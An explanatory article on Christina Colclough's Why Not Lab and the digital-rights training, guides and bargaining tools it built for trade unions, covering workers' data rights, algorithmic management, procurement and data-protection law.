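# The Why Not Lab: Christina Colclough's digital-rights training and tools for trade unions

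## What the Why Not Lab is, and why Colclough says unions need technical knowledge of their own

The Why Not Lab is a consultancy that helps trade unions deal with the software employers use to manage people. Christina Colclough, a labour-market researcher and former union official, founded and runs it. Since 2020 she has trained union staff and workplace representatives and written guides, questions and contract language for them, most of all for Public Services International (PSI), the global federation of public-service unions. *Unions and Digitalisation*, an online collection the Lab built with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation, also includes her work for Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, and for the German union confederation DGB. In Britain, Gill published a report by the Lab for the Trades Union Congress, based partly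 on interviews with unions and workplace representatives in late 2022. According to *Christina Colclough*, her author profile in the online magazine Social Europe, the Lab works only for progressive organisations, trade unions, public services and governments. That excludes most private companies but not the public employers with whom PSI's members negotiate.

Colclough came to the subject from research on industrial relations. She was at FAOS, Copenhagen University's employment relations centre, from 2001 to the end of 2007, first as coordinator of two research projects and then as a doctoral student, according to its profile *Christina Jayne Colclough*. She went on to be general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions and then head of EU affairs at UNI Europa. She then moved to UNI Global Union, a federation for the service sectors that says it represents more than 20 million workers (*Top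 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection*). There she led the work on the future of work as director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade, the title listed in the World Economic Forum's *Christina Colclough* entry.

UNI Global Union published two lists of demands, one on workers' data and one on the ethics of AI. FAOS and SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, both credit the lists to Colclough and describe them as the union movement's first on these subjects. *10 Principles for Workers' Data Rights and Privacy* (2017) gave unions ten points to use in collective bargaining and in agreements with multinational companies. *Principles for workers' data privacy and protection*, a summary by the South African labour research group LRS, gives the first demand as the right of workers to see, correct, block or erase the data an employer collects on them. The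 companion list, catalogued as the OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, sets out what unions should demand when AI enters a workplace. The International Labour Organization (ILO) had already issued a code of practice on protecting workers' data in 1997, and Colclough later drew on it.

Suppose a town council leases software that plans its homecare workers' routes. The workers' phones log when each visit starts and ends. The software uses those logs to estimate how long a visit should take, rank the workers by speed and mark one of them as likely to resign. This is an algorithmic system, meaning software that turns data into a score, prediction, ranking or decision. Either machine learning or a spreadsheet formula can do this. The prediction that the worker is likely to resign is an inference, a conclusion about a person that a system draws from data. Once the council uses these outputs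 to set shifts or judge performance, it is practising algorithmic management, a term that also covers hiring, monitoring and dismissing workers by such means. The workers' shop steward, a colleague they chose to represent them to management, may want the council to keep the ranking out of decisions about shifts. To make that binding, the union would write it into the collective agreement, its contract with the employer on pay and conditions.

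### The argument of the Union Action Guide

Colclough's *Digitalisation: A Union Action Guide* argues that the steward in this example needs to understand the software. PSI published the guide in 2020, in the first year of the pandemic, when employers were buying tools to watch staff at home and public authorities were rushing services online.

Colclough starts from the claim that technology is not inherently good or evil, and that its effects on workers depend essentially on the rules around it. The same route planner might shorten a care worker's drive or take time from her break. The claim matters because a union that thinks the technology itself determines the outcome can only accept or refuse it. But the claim is a little too strong. Colclough cites an estimate by the British union Unite, which has 1.4 million members, that automation could put over 230,000 of them out of work by 2035,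 and rules can more easily reduce losses on that scale than prevent them. Her own answer to job losses is a "People Plan", which would require employers who invest in disruptive technology to spend money on retraining their staff as well.

Colclough next argues that workers have weak data rights, meaning rights to know about, see, correct, block or limit the use of data about them, alone or through their union. She writes in the Guide that many data-protection laws exempt workers or protect them less than other citizens. She points out that even the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lacks stronger provisions on workers' data that the European Parliament had proposed. She blames industry lobbying, though the GDPR example shows only that the provisions were dropped, not who got them removed.

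Her later teaching material presents exemptions as less of a problem. In *Our Digital Future*, a course text for PSI's Asia-Pacific unions, Colclough and Barria (2021) report that 57 per cent of the region's 60 countries had a data-protection law and that these laws commonly covered workers, though Singapore's excluded employees and Australia's exempted most employee records. Consent was the bigger problem in the region, because most of the laws let employers process data once workers agreed, and someone who needs the job cannot easily refuse.

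Inferences make the problem worse, and they are the main reason Colclough wants collective rights as well as individual ones. A system predicts what a worker will do by comparing her with others who resemble her, so data that a colleague shared without much thought can count against her. A right to inspect her own file does not prevent this.

Colclough thinks unions can fill the gap through collective agreements without waiting for parliaments. She wants them to bargain over the employer's data from its collection to its deletion, and for a permanent role in assessing algorithmic systems before and after they go into use. Negotiators need to understand the technology to do this, and Colclough writes, "There is no way around having to acquire this knowledge". Stewards should be able to ask what a system is for, what data trained it, which groups it could harm and to whom it is fair, and later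 ask whether the results match the purpose. They also need to recognise when a reply doesn't answer their question, but she doesn't ask them to learn programming.

There is some evidence that unions were not yet doing this. Colclough and Barria describe a PSI review of existing clauses and guidelines on digital issues. Most covered training or the right to information and consultation about new technology, and fewer covered the right to disconnect after hours. Data rights and joint oversight of algorithms were among the gaps. Either a lack of knowledge or employers' refusal to discuss the subject could explain this pattern, and the review does not distinguish between them.

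### Why asking management is not enough

A steward may not be able to rely on the employer to explain how a system works, because managers may not understand it themselves. Colclough and Barria list "Management Understands" among the myths their course sets out to debunk, and they cite several public-sector failures. Australia's government announced refunds of $720 million to almost 400,000 welfare recipients after an automated system that used averaged annual income wrongly charged them with debts. In Britain, an exam-grading algorithm treated pupils from poorer neighbourhoods unfairly. Colclough and Barria reason that managers would have corrected the algorithms much sooner if they had understood the risks.

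They call this an assumption, and it may be wrong, because officials can understand a risk and still accept it when the savings look attractive or the people at risk have little voice. Either way, a union can't safely base an agreement on management's account. Colclough and Barria see an advantage for unions in management's lack of knowledge. Human resources departments often lag behind the technical departments, so a steward with some training may know more than the manager across the table. The advantage is limited, because a manager who does not understand the system cannot explain it, and the company that sold it may be the one with the answers.

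Alongside her case for workers, Colclough argues that public bodies lose the means to govern when their suppliers hold the data. For example, a city hires a contractor to run a service, and the contractor's system gathers data on it. The city sees the findings but not the data behind them, so it never learns to interpret the data itself and depends on the contractor even more at the next tender. Colclough wants contracts to give the public body at least joint access to the data and joint control over it. Unions have a stake in this beyond the quality of services, because a local authority that has lost control over how a service runs has less to offer them in bargaining.

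Colclough cites a World Bank estimate that government purchases came to about 12 per cent of world output in 2018, so the sums are large. It is less clear how often the cycle takes hold. According to a European Commission email of August 2020 that she quotes, EU procurement rules do not settle who owns the data from a contract, but contracts normally leave the rights with the public buyer. The second point weakens her argument. She looked for contracts with data clauses but could not obtain any, and she put counting them on her list of tasks for unions. A year later, still without a count, Colclough and Barria wrote that the private sector holds all the data from outsourced work because procurement guidelines do not mention data obligations. But contracts may include such obligations even if the guidelines do not mention them. The mechanism is still plausible, and unions can check for it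 in individual contracts.

One of the Guide's eleven headings covers government and procurement. The others cover work and workers' rights, trade and tax, development, public administration, local government, climate, health and social care, skills, the unions' own use of technology, and a closing summary. In each thematic section, Colclough reviews reports and debates, then ends with "areas of exploration", lists of things for unions to try or find out. The list for government ranges from workshops and case studies to, in the long term, worker data trusts, which would look after members' data on their behalf.

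The Guide alone would be of limited help to a steward preparing for a meeting next week. Colclough calls it a reference document, and it was more useful for setting an agenda. Its section on work lists requests for training modules for union leaders and stewards, guides with questions to put to management, and model articles for collective agreements. PSI went on to produce much of this. In 2021 it began training regional experts through Our Digital Future, a three-year project, and it followed this with a guide to questioning management and a database of contract clauses.

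### Hired experts and better laws

Colclough does not reject outside help. Unions already hire lawyers, and few members would want their subscriptions spent on turning every steward into a data analyst. In the Guide, she advises unions to pool their training to avoid duplication, open courses to union members from other countries, and work together to find data analysts. In *Workers’ rights*, a Social Europe article from the same year, she adds that unions need access to legal and data experts to coordinate members' requests for the data an employer holds on them.

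Colclough leaves judgements about fairness to workers' representatives. She argues in that article that no employer can assess fairness alone, because what is fair for the employer may not be fair for the workers. The same applies to a consultant, who can measure how often a scheduling system gives the worst shifts to part-timers but has no standing to decide whether the members should accept this. Colclough also wants checks on a system to continue after its launch, and by then a hired analyst may have moved on.

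The Why Not Lab is itself an outside expert and sells the kind of training that Colclough recommends, but others have reached a similar view, which supports her case. In a 2025 manual, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) advises unions to build in-house data teams and train all organisers and representatives, according to Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* (2025). The weakness of this approach is its cost. EFF, the American digital-rights group, notes that ETUC concedes in the manual how much technical work single unions would have to fund, and suggests cooperatives to share the burden.

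A programme with nine British education unions suggests that outside experts can also help a union build knowledge of its own. Connected by Data's *Lessons from education unions building power on AI* records that, by the end of the programme, several of the unions had reorganised internally and appointed people to lead on AI, and all nine had substantive work under way. Officers reported that they knew more and felt more confident. These changes inside the unions do not yet show whether members got better agreements.

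Europe's experience suggests that good laws would not make the training unnecessary. Colclough reads the GDPR as requiring employers to assess the impact of new technology that puts people's data at high risk, and to consult the workers. She writes in Social Europe that hardly any unions get to see these assessments, and few know they exist. She gives no count, but if she is right, unions have left a legal right unused for lack of knowledge. The EU's newer Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. It gives them and their representatives the right, as EFF puts it, "to peer inside the algorithms" that dispatch and pay them. To use that right, a union still needs someone who can understand the algorithms.

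Unlike bargaining, law also covers workplaces with no union. Colclough wants both, with unions first winning rights in agreements and legislation then spreading them.

Another objection is that unions may be learning about the wrong thing. Dencik et al. (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers*, cite Colclough among those who treat data rights as crucial to protecting workers. They accept that these rights can help expose pressing issues, but warn that they can also distract unions from the broader structural changes they need to organise. Colclough's Guide partly answers this objection by presenting stronger data rights as a step towards collective control of data. The worry about time remains, because union officers who work on data requests have less time to recruit members, and a union with few members will struggle to act on what it learns.

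### The position in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Colclough has focused more on public procurement. She and Hannah Johnston drew up six principles for procurement contracts, which first appeared in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book on AI and democracy. In June 2026 she returned to them in Social Europe's *Europe's €2 Trillion Lever* (2026), an article written with Simon Vinge, a Swedish union economist, and Jan Willem Goudriaan, who heads the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), which sponsored the article. The three argue that public bodies in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on procurement and could use that money to set conditions for technology companies, on matters from energy use and tax to fundamental rights.

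In the 2026 article, Colclough and her co-authors repeat her earlier claim that the public sector loses autonomy when data and systems are outside public control. In 2020 she asked for joint control of data as a minimum. They now propose barring suppliers from exploiting the data commercially and having governments consider owning the digital infrastructure themselves. In the Guide she focused on public authorities that lacked the skill to negotiate over data. She and her co-authors now stress that procurement law already permits their conditions, but that the political decision to use it has not been made.

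The argument that unions need technical knowledge of their own still holds. PSI (2025) developed a guide with Colclough and FES that helps unions question management about algorithmic systems and turn the questions into contract language. One condition in the 2026 article is that public bodies work with union representatives to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before introducing it, so those representatives will need to understand the system.

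## Training a union: whom to teach, what and in what order

Before a union trains anyone, it needs to know what its people can already do. In the Union Action Guide, Colclough suggests that unions test themselves with a data maturity framework, a scorecard that two organisations in Britain, Data Orchard and DataKind, developed for non-profits. A union rates itself on seven dimensions: uses, data, analysis, leadership, culture, tools and skills. Each dimension has five levels, "unaware", "emerging", "learning", "developing" and "mastering", with an explanation of what each requires. A union might find, for instance, that it has a decent membership database and someone who can analyse it, but leaders who never look at the results, in which case more software would not help much.

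British unions had reason to take such a test. In the survey behind the TUC's *Digital in UK unions* (2019), many rated their systems poorly, though there were good examples for most kinds of tool. The unions surveyed most often wanted to share good practice, build networks of digital staff across unions and look for trustworthy suppliers together.

The framework has two limits. It measures how an organisation handles its own data, so a union could reach the top level without knowing what an employer's scheduling software does. The scores are also self-assessments, and people who know little about data are poor judges of how little they know, so a union's score might even fall after good training. Public Services International later produced its own test, the Digital Impact Framework. According to its *Winning a digital world that works for workers*, the test covers a union's organisational,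 political and strategic practices, which brings it closer to what a bargaining union needs.

Colclough also wants unions to manage their own data properly. A union may hold its members' names, home addresses, wages, workplaces and legal cases. It can use data on wages and gender to look for pay gaps, but a hostile employer could use a leaked membership list to identify people to watch. She advises unions to decide what data to collect and why, how long to keep it, where to store it and who inside the union can see it. The British union Prospect helped develop Lighthouse, an online quiz-style guide that unions can use to rate how they handle data.

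The threat is real. Colclough reports that Prewave, a company whose software scanned social media and local news for early signs of discontent among employees, got into a European training event on unions and technology. In their 2021 course, Colclough and Barria advise unions to meet members on WhatsApp and gradually move them to Signal, which they recommend as fully encrypted. The advice is sound, but WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end. The better reason to switch is that WhatsApp's owner can learn more than Signal can about who contacts whom, and when.

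### Organisers, then leaders, then negotiators

PSI's Our Digital Future trained three groups in three years. In 2021 it began with Digital Rights Organisers, union members who would advise other unions in their region. In 2022 union leaders attended workshops on what their unions should do about the digitalisation of public services and jobs. Colclough and Johnston (2023) wrote the final year's course for negotiating officers, shop stewards, and the leaders and staff who support them in bargaining.

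This order makes sense for three reasons. Negotiators questioning management for the first time need someone to call when the answers come back, and in his foreword to the 2023 course, PSI's Daniel Bertossa tells them to use the organisers as a sounding board. Leaders have to agree before a demand about data can compete with a demand about pay. PSI also needed time to make tools for the negotiators. By early 2023, two of the three tools taught in the negotiators' course were ready, and the third was about to go online.

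The drawback was that stewards waited until the third year for a course of their own, while employers went on buying monitoring software. The plan also depended on trained people staying in their posts, but an organiser may change jobs or a leader may lose an election. PSI partly addresses this with *Teach Forward!*, a facilitator's guide with ready-made workshops that anyone who has taken the training can run for colleagues. A single union need not follow the same timetable and could brief its executive and train one officer and a few stewards in the same month, provided that the officer has time to help the stewards afterwards.

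### The 2021 course: eight claims to dispute

Colclough and Barria wrote their course for the Asia-Pacific organisers in June 2021, with three chapters that correspond to three workshops. In the first chapter, they challenge eight common claims: that everyone is heard in the debate about the future of work, that the robots are coming regardless, that digital technology raises productivity, that technical skills are the answer, that working from home is a promising future, that outsourcing is inevitable, that management understands its systems, and that digitalisation creates jobs.

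They are most convincing on inevitability, mainly because of the cases they collected from the region. In Nepal, the government relied on non-profit organisations to develop a phone app for counselling and monitoring pregnant women in remote areas. The programme collapsed because village mobile networks were weak, the power supply was unreliable, and nobody had properly involved the community health workers who were supposed to use it. In Indonesia, however, smart meters displaced meter readers and bill collectors. An organiser who knows both cases will ask about the particular system instead of assuming it will fail or succeed.

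On productivity, Colclough and Barria distinguish between processing information quickly and producing a good result. Australia's automated welfare debts, for example, were quick to issue but very expensive to undo. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They cite 2019 OECD research showing that productivity growth had fallen sharply across member countries despite digitalisation, but growth can fall for many reasons and might have fallen further without the technology. Their demand that employers be required to prove any efficiency they promise is more convincing.

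They answer the claim about jobs partly by citing an ILO figure that 1.3 billion people in Asia-Pacific work informally, most of them without social protection or decent conditions. A government's count of new jobs does not show how many are informal. They also cite a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that automation is likely across the region's industries. Employers can automate part of a job and keep the worker, so this forecast does not show how many jobs will disappear.

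Ready-made rebuttals suit organisers who have to persuade other unionists that the subject matters. They are less useful in a negotiation, where the manager may have figures for the system under discussion.

### Tomato soup and four types of algorithm

The second chapter covers data and algorithms. Colclough and Barria compare an algorithm to a recipe for tomato soup in which you cut 200 grams of onions, fry them, add garlic and then add two tins of tomatoes. If you fry the tomatoes instead of the onions, you get a different soup, because the result depends on the instructions and their order.

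They then borrow four types of algorithm from *Hello World* (2018), a popular book by the mathematician Hannah Fry. The table gives a workplace example of each, using the council software from the previous section for three of them.

| Type | What it does | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising | Puts options in order | Ranking homecare workers by speed |
| Classifying | Puts people or things in categories | Marking a worker as likely to resign |
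| Associating | Finds links | Connecting early shifts with resignations |
| Filtering | Picks out what seems important | Separating a caller's speech from background noise |

Most real systems combine several types, as Colclough and Barria point out. For example, earlier profiling may have classed women as more trustworthy homecare workers, and the software may also have linked early starts with men leaving the job. A man who applies for an early-morning homecare job is then unlikely to get an interview, though nobody decided to exclude men. Knowing the types helps a steward ask what a product called "workforce optimiser" ranks, whom it sorts and what it links, but it doesn't help them judge whether the product does any of this accurately.

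The recipe works well for rule-based software, in which a person has written each step. In one of the course's examples, a worker who is slower than the norm for two months is called to a formal meeting. A union can tell that someone chose the norm and the two-month limit, and it can ask to see the rule, dispute the norm or change the two months to six.

In machine learning, developers don't write the rules the system follows. They supply data, a goal and feedback, and the system works out how to reach the goal. Colclough and Barria illustrate this with Mary, a job applicant whom a system recommends. The employer discovers that she only wants a foot in the door, turns her down and records the reason. The system then looks for signs of loyalty in other applicants, although nobody programmed it to.

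But Colclough and Barria conclude that people have little control over such a system because it has no clear instructions, a conclusion that could discourage a steward too early. People still choose the data, the goal and the feedback, and a union can bargain over all three. In Mary's case, it could object to the employer's note about her motives or to the use of loyalty as a criterion. Suppliers of many machine-learning systems train a version and leave it fixed until the next one, though Colclough and Barria write as though these systems always go on learning by themselves. A steward should ask when the supplier last updated the system and with what data, and request a new check after each update.

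Their remark that most of what people call AI is rule-based is now a poor starting point, because employers buy many products built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

The chapter is also too hasty about discrimination. Colclough and Barria argue that data is biased because humans are, so an algorithm that uses it will discriminate. This often happens, but systems also do harm in other ways. The Australian debts came from a bad averaging rule, and a steward who looked only for prejudice in the data would have missed it.

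Two of their examples need correcting before anyone teaches them again. They present Clearview AI as a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It is a facial-recognition service that matches photographs, as Colclough had correctly written in the Guide a year earlier. They also write that Amazon's hiring system "only hired men". It was an experimental tool that learned to mark down women's CVs, and Amazon abandoned it. Such mistakes matter in a course for future trainers, because a manager who spots one wrong example can use it to dismiss a fair question.

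### Responses, and data that workers collect themselves

The third chapter is about what unions can do. Much of it concerns data rights and joint oversight of algorithms, which PSI later developed into separate tools. The rest is about technology that unions can use themselves. The main example is WeClock, a free app from the Young Workers' Lab at UNI Global Union. It logs data such as a worker's travel, breaks and use of work apps outside working hours, and keeps the data on her phone until she decides to share it. Homecare workers could use it to show how much time they spend travelling between clients.

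Colclough and Barria show two maps by Dan Calacci of MIT. The first lays the routes of union organisers who tested the app in New York over the number of Covid cases in each neighbourhood. Readers are asked to imagine that the organisers were homecare workers, so the map illustrates a method rather than anyone's actual working conditions. The second plots how often people in one workplace came within two metres of each other, to disprove the employer's claim about social distancing.

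The paper calls such location data indisputable, but an employer could easily dispute it. A phone's satellite positioning is typically accurate to about five metres in the open and less accurate indoors, so it cannot by itself show that two people stood less than two metres apart. It is much better evidence of longer journeys, such as a forty-minute drive.

Colclough and Barria give better advice on the order of work. A union should first choose a concrete campaign, then gather the data for it, protect that data, analyse it, turn it into a story or a picture, and campaign. Choosing the campaign first keeps the union from collecting data about members that it has no use for. They acknowledge that most unions would have to hire or borrow the skills for the analysis.

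### What changed in 2023

Colclough and her new co-author, Hannah Johnston, cut the course down for negotiators. They dropped the eight claims and Fry's four types, kept a short introduction to data and algorithms, and gave most of the remaining space to three practical tools: the Digital Bargaining Hub, the Negotiating Data Rights tool and the guide to co-governing algorithmic systems. Participants were to practise with the material they would use at work.

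The training kept the soup recipe, with two additions. Negotiators now learn to ask about a system's purpose and data as well as its instructions and their order. This is an improvement because a union can argue about purpose without technical knowledge. If the council wants its route planner to fit more visits into a shift, the workers can object to that even if the software works well.

However, the 2023 material also drops the explanation of machine learning. Colclough and Johnston mention machine learning as one kind of algorithmic system, alongside simple spreadsheets, but do not explain how a system learns from examples. This leaves the recipe as the only explanation for all software, only months after the release of ChatGPT had made learned systems widely familiar. A union that uses the 2023 material today should add the 2021 pages on machine learning, with the corrections above.

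The course also varied by region. In the version for Africa and the Arab countries, Colclough and Johnston (2023) added a passage on layoffs that makes governments responsible for retraining workers and paying for it. In the Guide, Colclough had put that duty on employers. The government is often the employer of PSI's members, but for workers at a private contractor the difference matters a great deal.

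The legal pages are the most out of date. Those on North America include a call for unions to act on a Canadian privacy bill that would have let private employers use some workers' data without consent, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Community's tech champions and two courses from 2026

A union can also train its own staff before its representatives, as the British union Community did. In Community's *Building a network of tech champions*, a participant describes a course that Colclough gave to staff from across the union so they could take up digital issues in members' workplaces. They studied what happens to workers' data at each stage, when to question management, and how to set up a tech forum, a regular place to discuss new systems with the employer. They also learned to run a survey with shop stewards. The survey is based on Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires employers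 to tell people what data they collect from them.

The participant's favourite exercise was the algorithm game, in which groups tried to write the steps of a recruitment algorithm and discovered how easily their own shortcuts became unfair. The game probably teaches more than the soup does, because someone who has ruled out a good candidate by accident has seen how a reasonable-looking rule can discriminate, and will know to ask an employer how it tested its own rules.

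The European courses of 2026 put more weight on law and policy. In January, industriAll Europe, the federation of European manufacturing unions, and the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) brought 25 trade unionists together for three days. Speakers included people from the OECD and the European Commission, and the programme covered national AI strategies, EU legislation and examples of bargaining in Finland, Italy, Poland and France. Participants heard that the share of EU manufacturers using AI had risen from 7 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent in 2024. Like Colclough, they rejected the idea that technology alone decides what happens to jobs.

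Such a workshop suits officers who lobby governments or coordinate bargaining across an industry. A steward with a meeting next week would get more from Community's exercises. Britain's TUC has announced two options closer to the steward's needs in its *Workers and Machines* newsletter. One is an introductory AI course for workplace representatives from TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh body. The other is a full-day forum in London on 11 March 2026, where representatives and officers could compare experiences of bargaining over AI.

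### What the training has achieved

There appears to be no independent evaluation of Our Digital Future, and Public Services International (PSI) does not seem to have published how many people it trained. Some indirect evidence comes from the *PSI Asia Pacific Regional Report (2019–2025)*, which covers the region for which Colclough and Barria wrote their course. Its seventeen sections recount strikes, court rulings and membership gains, but none is about digitalisation, and the report does not mention the Digital Rights Organisers. This may be because the report follows a plan that affiliates adopted in 2019, before the project began, although it also covers the pandemic, which was not in the plan. The organisers may still have been active, but PSI did not count their work among the region's main results.

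There is slightly more from Africa. Public Services International's *African and Arab countries Regional Report of activities 2020-2025* (2025) states that affiliates are using the Digital Bargaining Hub and learning from other countries' clauses, but that passage names no resulting agreement. Elsewhere the report gives precise figures, such as the growth of a Liberian health workers' union from 587 members to more than 5,800.

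At least a few stewards seem to have used the teaching at work. In the 2023 course, Colclough and Johnston write that some stewards had found their usual managers unable to answer the questions in the co-governance guide without going to colleagues. But Colclough and Johnston promote the guide themselves, and they do not say what the stewards won. Community's account also gives little detail about results. It gives no number of participants, describes changes in workplaces only as a hope, and mentions a course for representatives planned for later that year.

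Better records are possible. Connected by Data documented changes inside nine British education unions, and a union could cheaply do something similar by noting who attended a course, which of them questioned management in the following six months, what they learned, and whether any of it ended up in an agreement. Without such a record, the union cannot tell whether the course failed or the employer refused to negotiate.

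It is also unclear how many workplace representatives get any digital training. For Organise Lab's report *The Digital Skills Shortfall*, which the TUC Digital Lab listed in December 2024, Andy Twelves consulted roughly 114 shop stewards and other representatives in Britain on what was missing from their training. The launch notice gives no results, and a group that small could show which gaps representatives notice but not how common those gaps are. In a broader survey, *Workers’ Voices on Trade Union Education 2026*, the London university SOAS and the GFTU Educational Trust ask workers in Britain and Ireland, whether or not they belong to a union, about their experience of union courses and what kept them away. The organisers plan to launch their report in parliament at the end of 2026.

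## Finding out what data the employer takes, and setting limits on it

A union can't bargain over data that it doesn't know the employer has. Colclough's "data life cycle at work" gives unions four stages to ask about: collection, analysis, storage and off-boarding (her term for deleting data, selling it or passing it on). This helps because a personnel manager may know why the employer collects something but not where the supplier keeps it or what happens to it when the contract ends.

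### Questions for each stage

At the collection stage, the union asks which tools the employer uses, where their data comes from, whether management has told the workers, and whether workers can refuse a tool or block a source. Colclough (2020), in *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*, also wants shop stewards to have access to the data on behalf of a worker or a group. Colclough and Johnston list five ways in which employers obtain it:

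- Direct collection, from CVs, sickness records, shifts and hours.
- Purchased profiles, which data brokers compile on matters such as credit scores or the health of people in an area.
- Digital traces, such as the time a worker logs on, the documents she opens and the "concentration" time her office software reports.
- Sensors under desks, on doors, and in handheld scanners, badges and wearable devices.
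- Audio and video, including cameras, facial recognition and software that rates a call-centre worker's tone of voice.

Profiles that the employer buys are probably the hardest to discover, because nobody installs anything at the workplace. A steward can ask for the employer's contracts with data suppliers. Some vendors claim their audio and video systems can detect whether a worker is tired or unhappy. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a union there can demand its removal instead of negotiating its use.

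At the analysis stage, the union asks what the employer does with the data, what inferences it draws, and whether workers can see and challenge them. In her Social Europe article, Colclough calls for rights to correct, block or delete inferences. Blocking is the most useful. A prediction that a worker has a 70 per cent chance of resigning is hard to correct, because her staying wouldn't prove it wrong, but a union can block the employer from using it to decide whether to promote her.

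Employers may also use data for something other than their stated purpose. Union officials interviewed for *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK* (Brand, Dencik and Murphy, 2023) described cameras and vehicle trackers that employers introduced for security and then used to watch lunch breaks or discipline staff. Officials from two unions said that employers had broken assurances about trackers, so a verbal promise is not enough. *The Data Lifecycle at Work* (FES, 2025), a guide that PSI developed with FES and Colclough, tells unions to insist that employers use data only for the purpose they stated when collecting it.

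Storage raises questions about where the servers are, whose law applies and who can log in. In 2020 Colclough worried about proposals at the World Trade Organization to stop governments from requiring companies to keep data in the country. Negotiators left those proposals out of the text they published in July 2024, but many suppliers still use servers abroad. In the 2025 guide, FES makes access a stage of its own and merges storage with off-boarding. This is an improvement, because even if the server is secure, a worker can lose privacy when colleagues can see why she wants to change shifts.

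Off-boarding is easy to forget because the worker may have left the job by then. The union asks whether the employer will delete the data, whether anyone will buy or receive it, and whether workers can object. It asks the same questions about inferences drawn from the data, since a worker's next contractor could receive a low score.

### The Negotiating Data Rights tool

Public Services International (PSI) turned the life cycle into an online tool, Negotiating Data Rights, which it also lists as the "Digital Rights Tool". The tool comes with a spreadsheet in which stewards and union officers log what they learn about each system. At each step, users check whether their region's data-protection law gives them a right they can use. If it doesn't, they get ideas for closing the gap through bargaining.

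The tool has four parts, and each ends with limits for the union to seek. The limits in this table are examples.

| Part | What the steward records | A limit to bargain for |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | Each tool, its supplier and its purpose | No compulsory work apps on private phones |
| Data sources | What each tool collects, and from where | No data from breaks or time off |
| Automated decisions and profiling | Scores and predictions that affect workers | No discipline based on a score |
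| Third-party access | Outside companies that receive data, and why | No sale, and no reuse for the supplier's own products |

A steward should also record where the data is stored and when the employer will delete it, because none of the four parts is mainly about storage. Colclough and Johnston recommend working through the parts in order until the user knows the tool well, and they warn that getting the information from management takes time.

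The worksheet depends on management's answers. One way for a steward to check them is to coordinate access requests, in which workers ask for the data the employer holds on them. Colclough points out in Social Europe that the GDPR gives this right to individuals but doesn't stop a union from organising their requests. If ten cleaners receive location records and the worksheet lists no location tracking, management's account was incomplete. However, an official of the bakers' union told Brand and colleagues that employers refused to hand over camera footage even after a formal request.

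### What the law already gives

In the EU, the GDPR limits employers to the data they need for a stated purpose. Employers must tell workers what they collect and give them a copy of their data on request. Workers can demand that the employer correct errors and delete data it no longer needs. Article 88 allows national laws and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that these agreements must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, so an employer can't use an agreement to lower that standard.

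Colclough and Barria describe a Spanish decree that gives works councils the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The right is collective, so a works council can use it without a request from any individual.

Colclough writes that employers should not treat workers' consent as a legal basis for processing their data under the GDPR. This is nearly always right, but an employer can usually rely on another basis, such as a legal duty or its legitimate interests, so proving that consent was invalid may not end the collection. Colclough and Barria also advise that workers can have their union complain to the data-protection authority for them under Article 80. That article covers non-profit bodies active in data protection, so a union should first check that it qualifies.

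In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting employers and others refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might try to use such a rule against requests made during a pay dispute, so a union should check whether the proposal has become law before organising a round of requests. EU member states had to put the Platform Work Directive, which gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, into national law by December 2026.

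Indian law helps a steward much less. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets employers process data for "the purposes of employment" without consent. The Act's rights to see, correct and erase data depend on the worker having consented, so an employer that relies on the employment ground can leave her without them. Under the government's rules of November 2025, organisations' main duties also don't begin until May 2027. An Indian steward may therefore have to negotiate an agreement before she can request the copy of the data that a French steward can already request by law.

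Older legal summaries can overstate or understate what the law now covers. In their 2021 course, Colclough and Barria noted that Japan's law did not apply to public bodies. The law has covered local governments since April 2023, which matters to PSI's members there.

### An illustration: a street cleaner's wristband

Colclough and Barria report that employers in India ask municipal workers to use wearables while cleaning. In an invented example, a council gives Asha, a street cleaner, a wristband that records her location every minute, and says it is for her safety.

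At the collection stage, the union asks why safety requires a reading every minute. An alarm button that sends her location when she presses it would serve the purpose with far less data. If the council insists on tracking, the union can demand that the wristband switch off during breaks and at the end of the shift.

The council's software then analyses the readings and marks Asha as idle because she spent twelve minutes in one place, although she was clearing a blocked drain. In its own exercise, FES describes a similar problem with an app that clocks workers in and out when they are within five metres of the entrance. Hospital staff who help a patient to a car would lose working time. Satellite positioning can be wrong by about five metres, so the app could also clock out people who never left. Asha's union should seek a ban on using the wristband for rankings or discipline. If the council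 wants to plan better routes, it can use totals for a whole crew.

The supplier stores the readings on its own server, and Asha's supervisor can watch her move around the city. The union could limit access to a named safety officer and require deletion after seven days unless there is an accident. FES recommends keeping data in the country where people work, so that they have at least the protection of local standards. This would not help Asha much if those standards are weak. In the EU, the GDPR binds the council even if its supplier uses a server abroad, though local storage can make the rules easier to enforce. In either case, strict rules on access and deletion would protect her more than local storage would.

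When the contract ends, the supplier wants to remove the names from the routes and keep them to improve its product. But Asha is the only cleaner on her street at five in the morning, so anyone who knows the rota can identify her. Colclough and Barria warn that supposedly anonymous data often isn't anonymous. The union should demand that the supplier delete the routes and the scores, confirm this in writing, and pass neither to the next contractor.

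### WeClock: workers keep their own records

If management won't share its data, workers can log their own hours, movement and app use with WeClock. According to FES, UNI Global Union's Young Workers' Lab built the app with Okthanks and the Guardian Project, which makes privacy software. Dan Calacci of MIT, who worked on the app, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that the Android version also let workers mark the start and end of a shift, so they could compare their hours with their pay. An Apple Watch version was meant for people who can't take a phone into work.

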